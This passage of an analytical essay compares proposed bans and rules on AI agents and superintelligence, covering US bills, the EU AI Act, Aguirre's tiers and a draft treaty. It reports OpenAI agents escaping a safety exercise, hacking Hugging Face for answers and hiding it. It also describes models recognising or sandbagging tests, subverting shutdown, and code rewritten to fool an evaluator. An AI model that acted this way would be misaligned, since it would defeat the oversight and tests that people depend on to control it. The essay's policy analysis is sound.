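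Guidance can reasonably use words such as "usually", "typically" and "some degree" to show that there are exceptions. But under a prohibition, a company has to know whether its own product is an exception. Many legal systems require criminal laws to be clear enough for people to know in advance what is forbidden, and courts often resolve serious doubts in favour of the accused. If a law banned agents with "a high degree of autonomy", the maker of a coding agent that plans a whole project but asks before each command could reasonably argue that its product has little autonomy.

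Flexibility has the same drawback. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* calls for governance measures that can handle changes in an agent's goals, tasks and surroundings. That is good advice for a company supervising its own agents, but if the scope of a ban changed with an agent's tasks, a product could become illegal because a customer gave it a new job.

Cautious companies may also give up more than the law requires. Binding Chinese rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba were to close the agent features of their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, that day. Some users objected to losing long-term companions. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) describes these agents as humanlike and custom, so they had little in common with B despite the name.

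The rules may not have been the only reason the companies removed the feature. Doubao cited "product adjustment", and an industry observer quoted by Ma and Zhang thought the companies might also want to spend less on features that made little money. But if compliance was the main reason, the companies found it easier to remove the whole feature than to work out which parts were lawful. A company with a borderline agent might well do the same, particularly if the penalties were large.

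More precise wording would reduce these problems, but drafters would have to make choices that guidance can leave open. They would have to say whether an agent must have all five abilities on China's list or just one. Singapore's scales would need a cutoff and a rule for an agent that scores high on one and low on the other. Drafters can avoid some of these choices by forbidding a harmful practice, as the AI Act does with manipulation, or a dangerous ability, as some US bills of 2026 do.

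## Bills that ban dangerous abilities instead of agency

Lawmakers who want outright bans have mostly avoided the word "agent". The strictest US bills of September 2026 would ban AI that could overpower humanity, improve itself or escape human control, whether or not it works as an agent. Such bans can cover a model that only gives advice, which a ban on agents would miss. But an inspector can find an agent's loop in a program more easily than a dangerous ability in a model. The broadest of the bills may also already cover the models behind ordinary chatbots.

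### How Sanders and Casar define superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence in the United States. Its definition of artificial superintelligence changed between the announcement and the introduction.

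The early version, summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to have them. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

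The bill they introduced sets a higher threshold for a ban. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system now has to outperform humans in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The change could decide whether a current model is legal. Suppose a regulator lists 100 kinds of intellectual work, and a model equals people at 40 of them, beats them at 10 and does worse at the other 50. The model equals or beats people at 50 kinds of work, which is arguably a broad range, so the early wording bans it. The later wording counts only the 10 kinds at which the model beats people, which puts it far below the limit.

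Even the later wording leaves the regulator to decide which people to compare the model with and how to divide up the work. A model may write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a good lawyer. A model that translates well beats people at hundreds of tasks if each language counts separately, but at only one if translation counts as a single task.

### The precursor abilities

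Superintelligence on this definition may be some way off, so a second ban in the bill matters more at present. It covers any system that displays a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes the bill as defining this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five:

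- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these abilities, and purely internal use by a company counts as deployment.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current models. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get past restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on the bill's list of banned abilities.

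A defender of the bill could answer that "automate" means doing the whole job. OpenAI's agents don't do that, since they succeed on fewer than half of the research tasks its staff give them. But the bill also covers AI that greatly accelerates research. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its research. A court could easily decide that doubling the speed counts as greatly accelerating research.

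Deception is the broadest item. A chatbot that can write a spy novel can write a convincing lie, and a poker program has to bluff. Separating ability from tendency would help. A model that could write an excellent phishing email but always refuses has the ability to deceive but little tendency to. If "displays" refers to ability, system A, the chatbot with memory, is illegal. If it refers to tendency, the regulator has to rely on behavioural tests, which the most capable models are increasingly good at recognising.

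The sponsors were also unsure how to treat the ability most relevant to losing control. In their early summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The press release of the same day, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban systems with such abilities. A developer that discovered this behaviour in a new model would have to remove it under the summary, but might already have committed a crime under the press release's version, which would give developers a reason not to look for it.

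### The pause, the penalties and the bill's prospects

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, defined, according to Stan, as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. The EU AI Act imposes extra duties at the same threshold, but this bill would stop development immediately. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

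The pause is the clearest part of the bill, because a company can estimate its training compute in advance. Its length is much less clear, because new government departments can take years to set up and Congress could make the pause permanent by never funding the last few staff.

The pause also fits badly with the ban on precursors. If nearly every model above 10^25 operations can deceive people or speed up AI research, the permanent ban already covers those models and leaves almost nothing to pause. The sponsors presumably expected many advanced models to be legal. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of medical breakthroughs. His comments support a narrower reading of the list of precursors than Reason's, but a company facing these penalties would hardly want to rely on them.

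If the bill passed, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. They compare these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. To justify the bill, Sanders's office also quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling" of its models if they advanced faster than its safeguards, cites similar statements by Meta and OpenAI, and argues that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

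Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of AI companies had endorsed it. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it lapses and the sponsors have to introduce it again. In November Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" in the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which in turn builds even better AI. He hoped some Republicans would support it. He can't take a definition of recursive self-improvement from the old bill, which, as Reason points out, uses the term once and never defines it.

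A bill in the United Kingdom also seeks to ban superintelligent AI, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* on 8 September.

### Khanna's bill on self-improving AI

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has drafted a narrower bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that recursively improve themselves and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Both bans would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. At the end of September, Khanna had shared a summary with the broadcaster CNBC and planned to introduce the bill.

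The wording on containment and shutdown is the best targeted in any of these bills. Bengio expected almost any capable agent to have avoiding shutdown as a subgoal. A containment control is also specific, such as a network restriction or a step limit in a settings file, so an inspector can check who changed it and when. An agent that raised its own step limit from 10 to 10,000 would leave a trace unless it also tampered with the log.

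"Core objectives" is a much weaker term. A company can see whether a goal it wrote into its agent's scaffold has changed, but nobody can say for certain whether a goal the model picked up in training has changed or was always the same.

Self-improvement is also hard to write a rule against because people are usually involved. Suppose a coding agent at an AI company proposes 200 changes to the program that trains its successor, and an engineer approves 194 of them after a quick look. The agent has not altered its own settings, and a person authorised every change, but the successor will be better at proposing changes and the cycle can repeat. If Khanna's ban covers this, it covers normal work at the leading companies. But companies can stay legal by hiring people to click "approve" if human approval exempts the agent, and Claude Code's users already approve 97% of the requests they see.

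Khanna would also put independent auditors inside every leading AI company and require licences to train and deploy models. The agency would set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches. It would be a crime for employees to disable safeguards, logging or containment systems, or for anyone to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. These offences mostly avoid the problem of definitions, because a prosecutor would only have to show what a person did.

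Bills that ban dangerous abilities would need an exception for safety testing, though. UK AISI, for example, switched off Mythos 5's hacking safeguards for its July tests. Making this a crime in every case would stop researchers from finding the abilities the bill is meant to restrict.

### A bill that names agents and lets development continue

The Stop Rogue AI Act, the bill that names agents, is the mildest. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 3 September, the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that the act would direct NIST to write standards for discovering, verifying, monitoring and controlling the agents on an organisation's network.

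The sponsors worry that a hospital or electricity company could have agents it doesn't know about. An employee may have started one, or it may have come inside a supplier's software. The standards should let the organisation find each agent, identify who built it, watch what it does and cut off its access if something looks wrong.

Gottheimer compared this to putting a driver's licence on every agent in the country. The comparison overstates the bill's reach, because driver's licences are mandatory and Common Dreams reports that the guidelines would be voluntary. Lawler said the bill is not meant to slow anything down. He rejected a pause because it "does not invent a kill switch" and would let other countries get ahead.

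A loose definition of an agent does little harm here, because if the standards accidentally cover system C, the invoice script, the company just adds a line to its inventory. The bill could help a stricter law later, since a regulator can't enforce a limit on agents that nobody knows are running. By itself, the bill would let a developer build an agent of any ability, as long as customers could find it and switch it off. Their ability to do so can't be taken for granted with the most capable agents. This bill will also lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

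### Why a ban on an outcome comes too late

Campaigners often asked governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as whatever AI might lead to human extinction. In an online essay in September 2025, a corporate lawyer raised the main objection to such outcome bans, which is that a law defined only by the final disaster can't apply until the disaster has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce the rule.

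The law can already act before harm occurs. In Europe, a company can be fined for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data. In the United States, supplying restricted software abroad without a licence can be an offence even if nobody has misused it. The lawyer wanted AI law to work the same way by banning *precursor* abilities, which a system would need before it could cause the catastrophe. The examples were copying itself without help, acquiring resources on a growing scale and deceiving people systematically.

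Nuclear controls were the model for these bills. Inspectors account for nuclear material rather than looking for "weapons that might end humanity", and pay special attention to amounts of at least 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly what a bomb might take. Missile controls similarly use thresholds of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range.

The lawyer's larger fear was that companies would treat a vague ban as they treat tax law. A multinational can legally avoid perhaps 80% of the tax lawmakers wanted it to pay. A tax system survives that, but a ban on AI that could kill everyone might not be much use if companies avoided 80% of it. Fines would not prevent this if companies could treat them as a cost of doing business.

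The Sanders and Casar bill partly follows this advice. Its definition covers systems *able* to destroy or disempower humanity, so in principle the ban applies before a system does either. In practice, a prosecutor would have to prove that a system could do something no system has ever done, and experts for the two sides would disagree. The list of precursors would give the bill its force. The bill's prison sentences are also harder to write off as a business expense than fines.

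The nuclear comparison is imperfect because inspectors can weigh plutonium but have no similar way to measure deception. A regulator could set a threshold on a test, for example that a system may succeed in no more than 5% of attempts to copy itself to another computer. But the result depends on the scaffold, the number of attempts and whether the model performs as well as it can. A developer could also get a pass by training the model to do badly on the test.

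Precisely defined precursors can also cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. One critic replied to the lawyer by citing the US ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features. The critic thought many of the features were mostly cosmetic, so the ban covered some military-style rifles and left more powerful hunting rifles on sale. The precursor "modifying its own functions" could have the same problem. It could cover a chatbot that saves a note about its user's preferred language, because the note changes the chatbot's later behavior in a trivial way, and leave out a model that could plan a coup but never alters itself.

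Another reply, from a lawyer in Tokyo, questioned whether bright lines are needed at all. Japan's tax authority keeps some of its rules vague, publishes answers to companies' questions and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. This works because companies expect the authority to be competent and fair. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would not start with that reputation, and vague rules that carry 20-year sentences would be hard to defend in an American court. The Japanese approach is more promising for an agency that grants licences, because the worst outcome for an honest company is being refused one.

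### Banning what developers intend

A law could also avoid the definition problem by focusing on what the developer is trying to do. In an earlier online discussion, a writer who supported a ban questioned whether fuzzy definitions were a problem, since courts often work with them. Whether a killing is murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended and believed, which nobody can observe directly. A law could similarly forbid research *aimed at* creating AI that is more capable in general than humanity, and leave a jury to decide whether a project had that aim.

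The writer thought such a ban would slow research even if people could evade it. Researchers like to publish their work, and most want to feel that society regards it as good or at least harmless, so a clear statement that it is a crime would deter many of them. Another participant was less sure, noting that strong encryption software spread abroad despite former US export controls.

Intent would be fairly easy to prove now, because leading AI companies say publicly that they want to build superintelligence or automate research. They would stop saying so once the law took effect. The writer also foresaw that a developer could excuse itself by claiming to build something that was good at thinking but bad at acting. LawZero makes roughly that claim about Scientist AI and appears to mean it. A jury would have to distinguish LawZero from a company that made the same claim insincerely.

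A more serious problem is that developers can create dangerous abilities without intending to. Suppose a company trains a coding agent to fix its customers' bugs, and the agent turns out to be able to run AI research with hardly any help. The company would be innocent under a law that requires intent. Under a law that requires recklessness, it would be guilty if it knew there was a serious risk of this and went ahead anyway. Under strict liability, which the lawyer favoured, it would be guilty whatever it knew.

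Reason criticises the Sanders and Casar bill because its criminal penalties reach reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Recklessness is probably the right standard for such a ban. Training produces surprises so often that a ban limited to deliberate violations would excuse most of the cases that matter, but it would be unjust to imprison engineers for a result they had no reason to expect. However, a developer can only knowingly disregard a risk if it can tell what the forbidden result is, and it can't tell that from the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence. The lawyer also didn't think that courts' experience with murder settles the matter, because a wrong verdict in a murder trial is a tragedy for a few people that society can absorb.

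### Systems B and E under the Sanders and Casar bill

Applying the bill's main tests to system B (the coding agent) and system E (the group of agents) shows how much of agency the bill covers.

| Ability in the bill | B: coding agent | E: group of agents | Part of agency involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats people in most domains | Probably not | Probably not | None; this is intelligence |
| Could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | No sign of it | No sign of it | Planning and acting without a person |
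| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Perhaps, at an AI company | More likely | Working out the method, planning |
| Gets around restrictions to hack | Yes, with a model like Mythos 5 | Yes, with such a model | Acting without a person |
| Helps to design weapons | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | None; advice is enough |
| Deceives humans | Yes, if ability is enough | Yes, if ability is enough | None; a single message is enough |
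| Modifies its own functions | Yes, if it can edit its scaffold | Yes, if a member can edit another | Acting without a person |

B risks being banned mainly because of its model and its access to files. A coding agent edits programs, and its own scaffold is a program, so B can modify its own functions unless the developer locks those files. Whether B accelerates AI research depends on the customer, so the same product might be legal at a bank and illegal at an AI company. The developer can't know which case will apply when it trains the model.

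For E, a court would have to decide whether the bill's "system" means the group or each member. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports a real example, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment. They tried to hide this, and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. A member that only passed messages along might display none of the six characteristics, but the group clearly got around its restrictions, so a sensible law would have to count the group as the system.

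The bill handles system D, the question-answering model with an obedient user, better than a ban on agents would, because it outlaws D if D can explain how to make a biological weapon. That deals with the misuse problem that Bengio's proposal left unsolved. The bill also rightly keeps system C legal.

The list mostly leaves out goals. The bill treats a system that hacks, deceives and speeds up research on a person's instructions the same as one that does these things to pursue a subgoal of its own. Subverting shutdown comes closest to capturing goal-directedness, since a system that resists being switched off behaves as if it still had something to achieve. Khanna's wording on core objectives also touches on goals. Office of Rep. Sherman, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, describes a proposal that explicitly addresses the risk of AI becoming a "creature" with its own objectives,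 and states that almost nobody is researching how to prevent this.

### Aguirre's three properties

In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed looking at combinations of properties. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. He reads "AGI" as *autonomous* general intelligence and describes it as the overlap of autonomy, intelligence and generality (the range of tasks a system can do).

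He thinks the danger comes mainly from combining high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy, and that most of the benefits don't require all three. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is highly intelligent, but narrow and passive. A self-driving car combines autonomy with skill in one job. A chatbot can be intelligent and general but respond only when prompted. A system strong in all three could replace people and escape their control, so he wants companies to build powerful tools without combining all three at a high level.

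The rules would get stricter the more of the three properties a system is strong in. A system weak in all three would need no special safety measures. One strong in one or two would face requirements suited to its risks, and one strong in all three would need the most demanding proof of safety before anyone built or used it. Its developers would also face strict liability for harm. Systems that are clearly weak, narrow or passive would be exempt from that liability, which would give companies a financial reason to keep them that way.

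Above these tiers, Aguirre sets fixed limits of 10^27 operations for training and 10^20 operations per second for a running system. Systems over either limit would be illegal until countries agreed to raise it. A computer running at 10^20 operations per second would take about 116 days to reach the training limit. The limit on speed partly answers Osogami's objection to rules that count only training computation.

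Aguirre's approach spares more harmless AI than the Sanders and Casar list does. A chatbot would not reach the top tier just because it can lie well, and a theorem prover with no tools would have little besides intelligence. Autonomy also counts in Aguirre's approach, but not in most of the bill's tests. However, the approach needs a definition of "strong" for each of the three properties, so a company could dispute three thresholds instead of one. For example, B is autonomous and intelligent, and its maker would call it a narrow tool for programmers. But it runs on a general model and can use any command, so it could write a legal letter or book a flight if asked. Whether B belongs in the top tier depends on whether generality refers to the product's purpose or its abilities.

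The same goes for autonomy, which a customer can add to an exempt chatbot with an ordinary scaffold, as the shop owner did. Aguirre's liability rules could address this if they also applied to whoever changed the system, but the model's developer would have to know how much of the risk it was still responsible for. His outright prohibition avoids this problem because it depends on computation rather than the three properties.

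His institute, the Future of Life Institute, later published a bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act* (4 December 2026). It would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would ban the most dangerous systems outright.

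## Who must comply, how it is checked and what would slow down

The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply before anyone uses or deploys a system. A rule can also apply earlier, when a company is planning a training run, or later, when a customer connects a finished model to the customer's email. The timing determines who has to comply, what an inspector can examine, and whether the rule slows the growth of AI's abilities or only their use.

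### Before training

Before a training run, when nothing dangerous exists yet, an inspector can see the chips, the code, the data and the planned amount of computation. The inspector can also see whether the developer intends to train the model on long chains of tool calls, because the developer has to build the practice tasks and the program that scores them. Few companies can afford a large run, so few have to comply.

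But nobody can tell from a plan exactly what a model will be able to do, or whether someone will later run an ordinary question-answering model in a loop. Further training of an existing model may escape notice altogether, because it can be done with few chips.

The commenter who asked for a clearer guideline in 2023 proposed having a standard AI model evaluate a developer's code. This was meant to make it cheap to decide whether a project is legal, since the developer needs to know that before paying for it. The commenter also thought the procedure would make it harder for established companies to use the rules against newcomers, and that regulators would worry more about powerful AI if they saw software taking over their jobs.

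The commenter expected many inconclusive answers. The 25% chance of a useful evaluator arriving in time is probably too low if the task is sorting training plans, since a model can read a reward formula or a list of tools, and too high if the task is finding hidden goals. Developers could also keep rewriting their code until it fooled the evaluator. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of doing so, 300 rewrites would give a 95% chance that at least one got through. A regulator would have to keep the evaluator on its own computers and limit the number of submissions.

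### Before release

After training, testers can give the model tools and watch what it does. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for developers of the most capable models calls for testing the model inside a scaffold, over whole sequences of actions, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Developers who follow the code have to check for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If they find an unacceptable risk, they have to restrict the model or withhold it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests, order changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

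These tests miss bad behaviour that a model hides. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Pistillo and most of the other contributors work at Apollo Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI.

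Tests before release also miss problems that depend on the customer. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office. The first attempt lost money, but the results improved a lot with better models and a second agent as "CEO". The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An inspector who had seen only the second office trial would have had little reason to expect this.

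### When someone adds tools

Once someone builds a scaffold, an inspector can see which tools the system has, what those tools can change and when the system must ask a person. But a competent programmer can write a simple scaffold in an afternoon, so a rule at this stage would apply to a huge number of people, most of them unknown to any regulator.

The agent also keeps changing after the inspection. The law firm Bristows distinguishes three kinds of change. An agent may choose among tools that its developer has documented, its model may keep learning from users, or its behaviour may drift as it accumulates memories and finds unplanned uses for its tools. Under the EU AI Act, an unforeseen change can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment, but the three kinds may look the same from outside. Bristows recommends saving regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory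 and permissions, so that an inspector can later work out what changed and when.

Bristows also suggests how to count system E, the group of agents. It may be several systems if companies put the agents on the market independently, and one system if the agents are only internal parts. This test is practical for a law that requires paperwork, but under a ban it would invite evasion, because a company could sell the planner and the workers separately and let the customer combine them.

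### One company's model, another company's agent

Suppose a French company trains a language model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it under an open licence. A Spanish company uses the model to build a recruitment agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants, emails them and books interviews. A supermarket chain buys the agent.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the AI Act treats the model and the agent as two separate things to regulate, so the duties fall on all three companies:

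- The French company is the provider of a general-purpose model. It has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Because the model is open and below the 10^25 limit, the company escapes some of the duties to document it, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.
- The Spanish company is the provider of the agent. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so from 2 December 2027 the company will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. It already has to design the agent to tell applicants that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting.
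- The supermarket is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, and has a separate set of duties.

The EU's AI Office supervises the model, while national authorities supervise the agent. If the French company had built both, the AI Office would supervise both, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

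The weak point is information. The Spanish company needs to know the model's limitations to manage the agent's risks, but the exemption for open models may leave it without the documents. The French company can't foresee the risks of an agent it has never heard of. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that model developers can't finish managing agents' risks in advance, and that risk management has to continue once the agent is in use.

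If the Spanish company had sold the agent only for summarising meetings and the supermarket began using it to rank applicants, the supermarket would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under a July 2026 amendment, the Spanish company would have to supply technical documents, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose agent would still count as high-risk despite a disclaimer if the seller's other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

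Osmond and Jego point out that the Act doesn't settle who is liable when a company runs someone else's open model in a loop with access to a live database and the combination does something neither company foresaw. They also argue that the division between provider and deployer no longer holds in such a setup. That overstates the problem, because the roles in the example are clear enough.

The Act can divide duties because each company has something useful to do, such as documenting, testing or keeping logs. A ban is harder to divide. If the French company were liable for every agent anyone built on its model, it could hardly publish the model. If only the Spanish company were liable, the regulator would have to find everyone who wrote a similar scaffold, and nobody could take back the published model.

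### Inside the developer

Companies use their strongest models themselves before they sell them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and that Anthropic made substantial internal use of Opus 4.7. It is unclear whether the Act covers this internal use. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service. But a company that gives a model to its own staff may already have put it into service. California's SB 53 is clearer, and requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

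While a developer is using a system internally, an inspector inside the company could see more than at any other stage, including the logs, the agents' permissions and the alarms. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that outsiders, by contrast, can't reliably tell which systems a developer runs internally, what those systems can do or whether the promised safeguards are in use.

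Even the companies' own staff see very little of what their agents do. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts, so they read at most one in a million of the total. An inspector with a hundred times as many readers would still depend on the software to select what they read.

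Companies now voluntarily publish figures on how much of their work, checking and decision-making they have handed to agents, but each measures this differently. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want a US government standards centre to set common rules for reporting it. Reporting alone would not restrict agents, but without it a regulator couldn't tell whether a company was obeying a limit on internal agents. A rule that applied only at release would miss most of the 2026 incidents, which happened during tests and internal work.

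### The pressure to use agents

*AI Agents Under EU Law* sorts common commercial agents into nine categories, including customer service agents that pay refunds, finance agents that process invoices and IT agents that restart servers. Companies already use agents like these on a large scale, so their customers as well as AI developers would resist a ban.

Developers also need agents for their own research. Anthropic estimates that agents led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures overstate how much agents have replaced people. Agents fail at many of the research tasks they are given, and people still set the overall direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

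But people are increasingly what slows the work down. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If agents do a share f of a project and do it s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. If agents are ten times as fast, handing over half the work makes the project 1.8 times as fast, handing over 90% makes it 5.3 times as fast, and handing over 99% makes it 9.2 times as fast. The last few human tasks, which include checking and approving what the agents do, are therefore the most tempting to hand over. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies expect an early lead to become permanent once models help build their successors, so each has a strong reason not to wait while others proceed.

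### Slower use and slower progress

A ban on selling agents would immediately slow their spread through the economy. It would do much less to slow the growth of AI's abilities if developers could still use agents internally. Developers would have less money for training because of lost sales, but they could use the chips that had served customers for experiments.

Banning agents inside laboratories too would slow research directly. METR thinks Anthropic's internal use of AI is probably one reason the pace at which its models improve on well-specified tasks has doubled. If agents account for all of that gain, removing them would halve the pace. The effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could still ask a chatbot for code and run it themselves, as the user of system D does.

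AI abilities also grew quickly before agents did much research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Human researchers made nearly all of that progress. A ban on agents would let them keep working and the supply of chips keep growing, so it would do little to slow underlying ability unless agents were already doing most of the research.

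The 2023 commenter similarly worried that developers might respond to limits on training compute by building systems out of smaller modules. The public might then believe in a pause while abilities grew at 95% of the old rate.

### Whether abilities would build up behind a ban

If agents keep improving while a ban keeps them off the market, people may face several years of progress at once when it ends. If the length of task that agents can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months inside laboratories, it would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year ban on sales. Even if the ban halved that pace, to one doubling every 7.2 months, the length would grow tenfold. Customers, regulators and people who defend computer systems would have had no chance to adjust in stages.

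A ban on training agents would leave developers with less to release when the ban ended, because they would still have to do the agentic training. They could do it quickly, however, if they had spent the two years improving the models that agents run on and collecting chips.

How the limits end therefore matters. Osogami's step limit rises gradually, so each increase releases a small amount of new ability. The commenter favoured a modest limit on how fast training compute may grow, which also avoids lifting every restriction at once. A sudden release could still be safer than no delay if researchers had used the time to solve alignment, but they would have had fewer agents in ordinary use to learn from.

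### A treaty on training and research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025 meant to stop this build-up by limiting training, chips and research together. It would start with the United States and China and then add other countries. The United States and China could each veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system.

Under the treaty, developers could do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, they would have to hand in the code and data, state how much computation they expect to use, and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs above 10^24 would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For models that already exist when the treaty starts, the limit on further training would be 10^23.

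The treaty avoids much of the difficulty of defining superintelligence. It presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to establish how much computation was used.

Training compute is easier to check than agency because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden group isn't much use for illegal training. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find sites with 100,000 such chips and probably those with 10,000, but expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

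A ban on agents would be much harder to verify than a restriction on training, because the same chips can run a legal chatbot or an illegal agent. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could prevent training by requiring slow cables. Slow cables would not stop a customer from turning a model into an agent by running it in a loop.

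The treaty does more collateral damage to science, and the ban on agents does more to present business.

| Activity | Ban on agents | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Selling today's coding agents | Forbidden | Allowed on monitored chips |
| Training a theorem prover without tools above 10^24 FLOP | Allowed | Forbidden without an exception |
| Training a small agent below 10^22 FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed if it involves no banned research |
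| Designing a more efficient AI chip | Allowed | Restricted |

The research restrictions are the least precise part. They cover work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it necessary. If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could, after four years, produce what takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, and ordinary computers might eventually be enough.

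A committee would decide what counts as restricted research. In an online discussion, one reader suggested requiring researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions, and ruling out very broad ones, such as predicting text. One of the drafters replied that they had no good answers yet about the details. The treaty therefore still has a definition problem, but it has to define restricted research rather than agents, which affects fewer people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and inspectors could interview many of them. Doing the same at chip companies would be harder because they have around a million employees.

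The treaty's drafters also let people go on using existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by running. That judgement is now out of date, since a year later agents led a quarter of Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues themselves say that once models can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how they train them. A treaty signed now would probably need some limit on agents in AI research, and compliance would be difficult to check.

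### Rivalry between states

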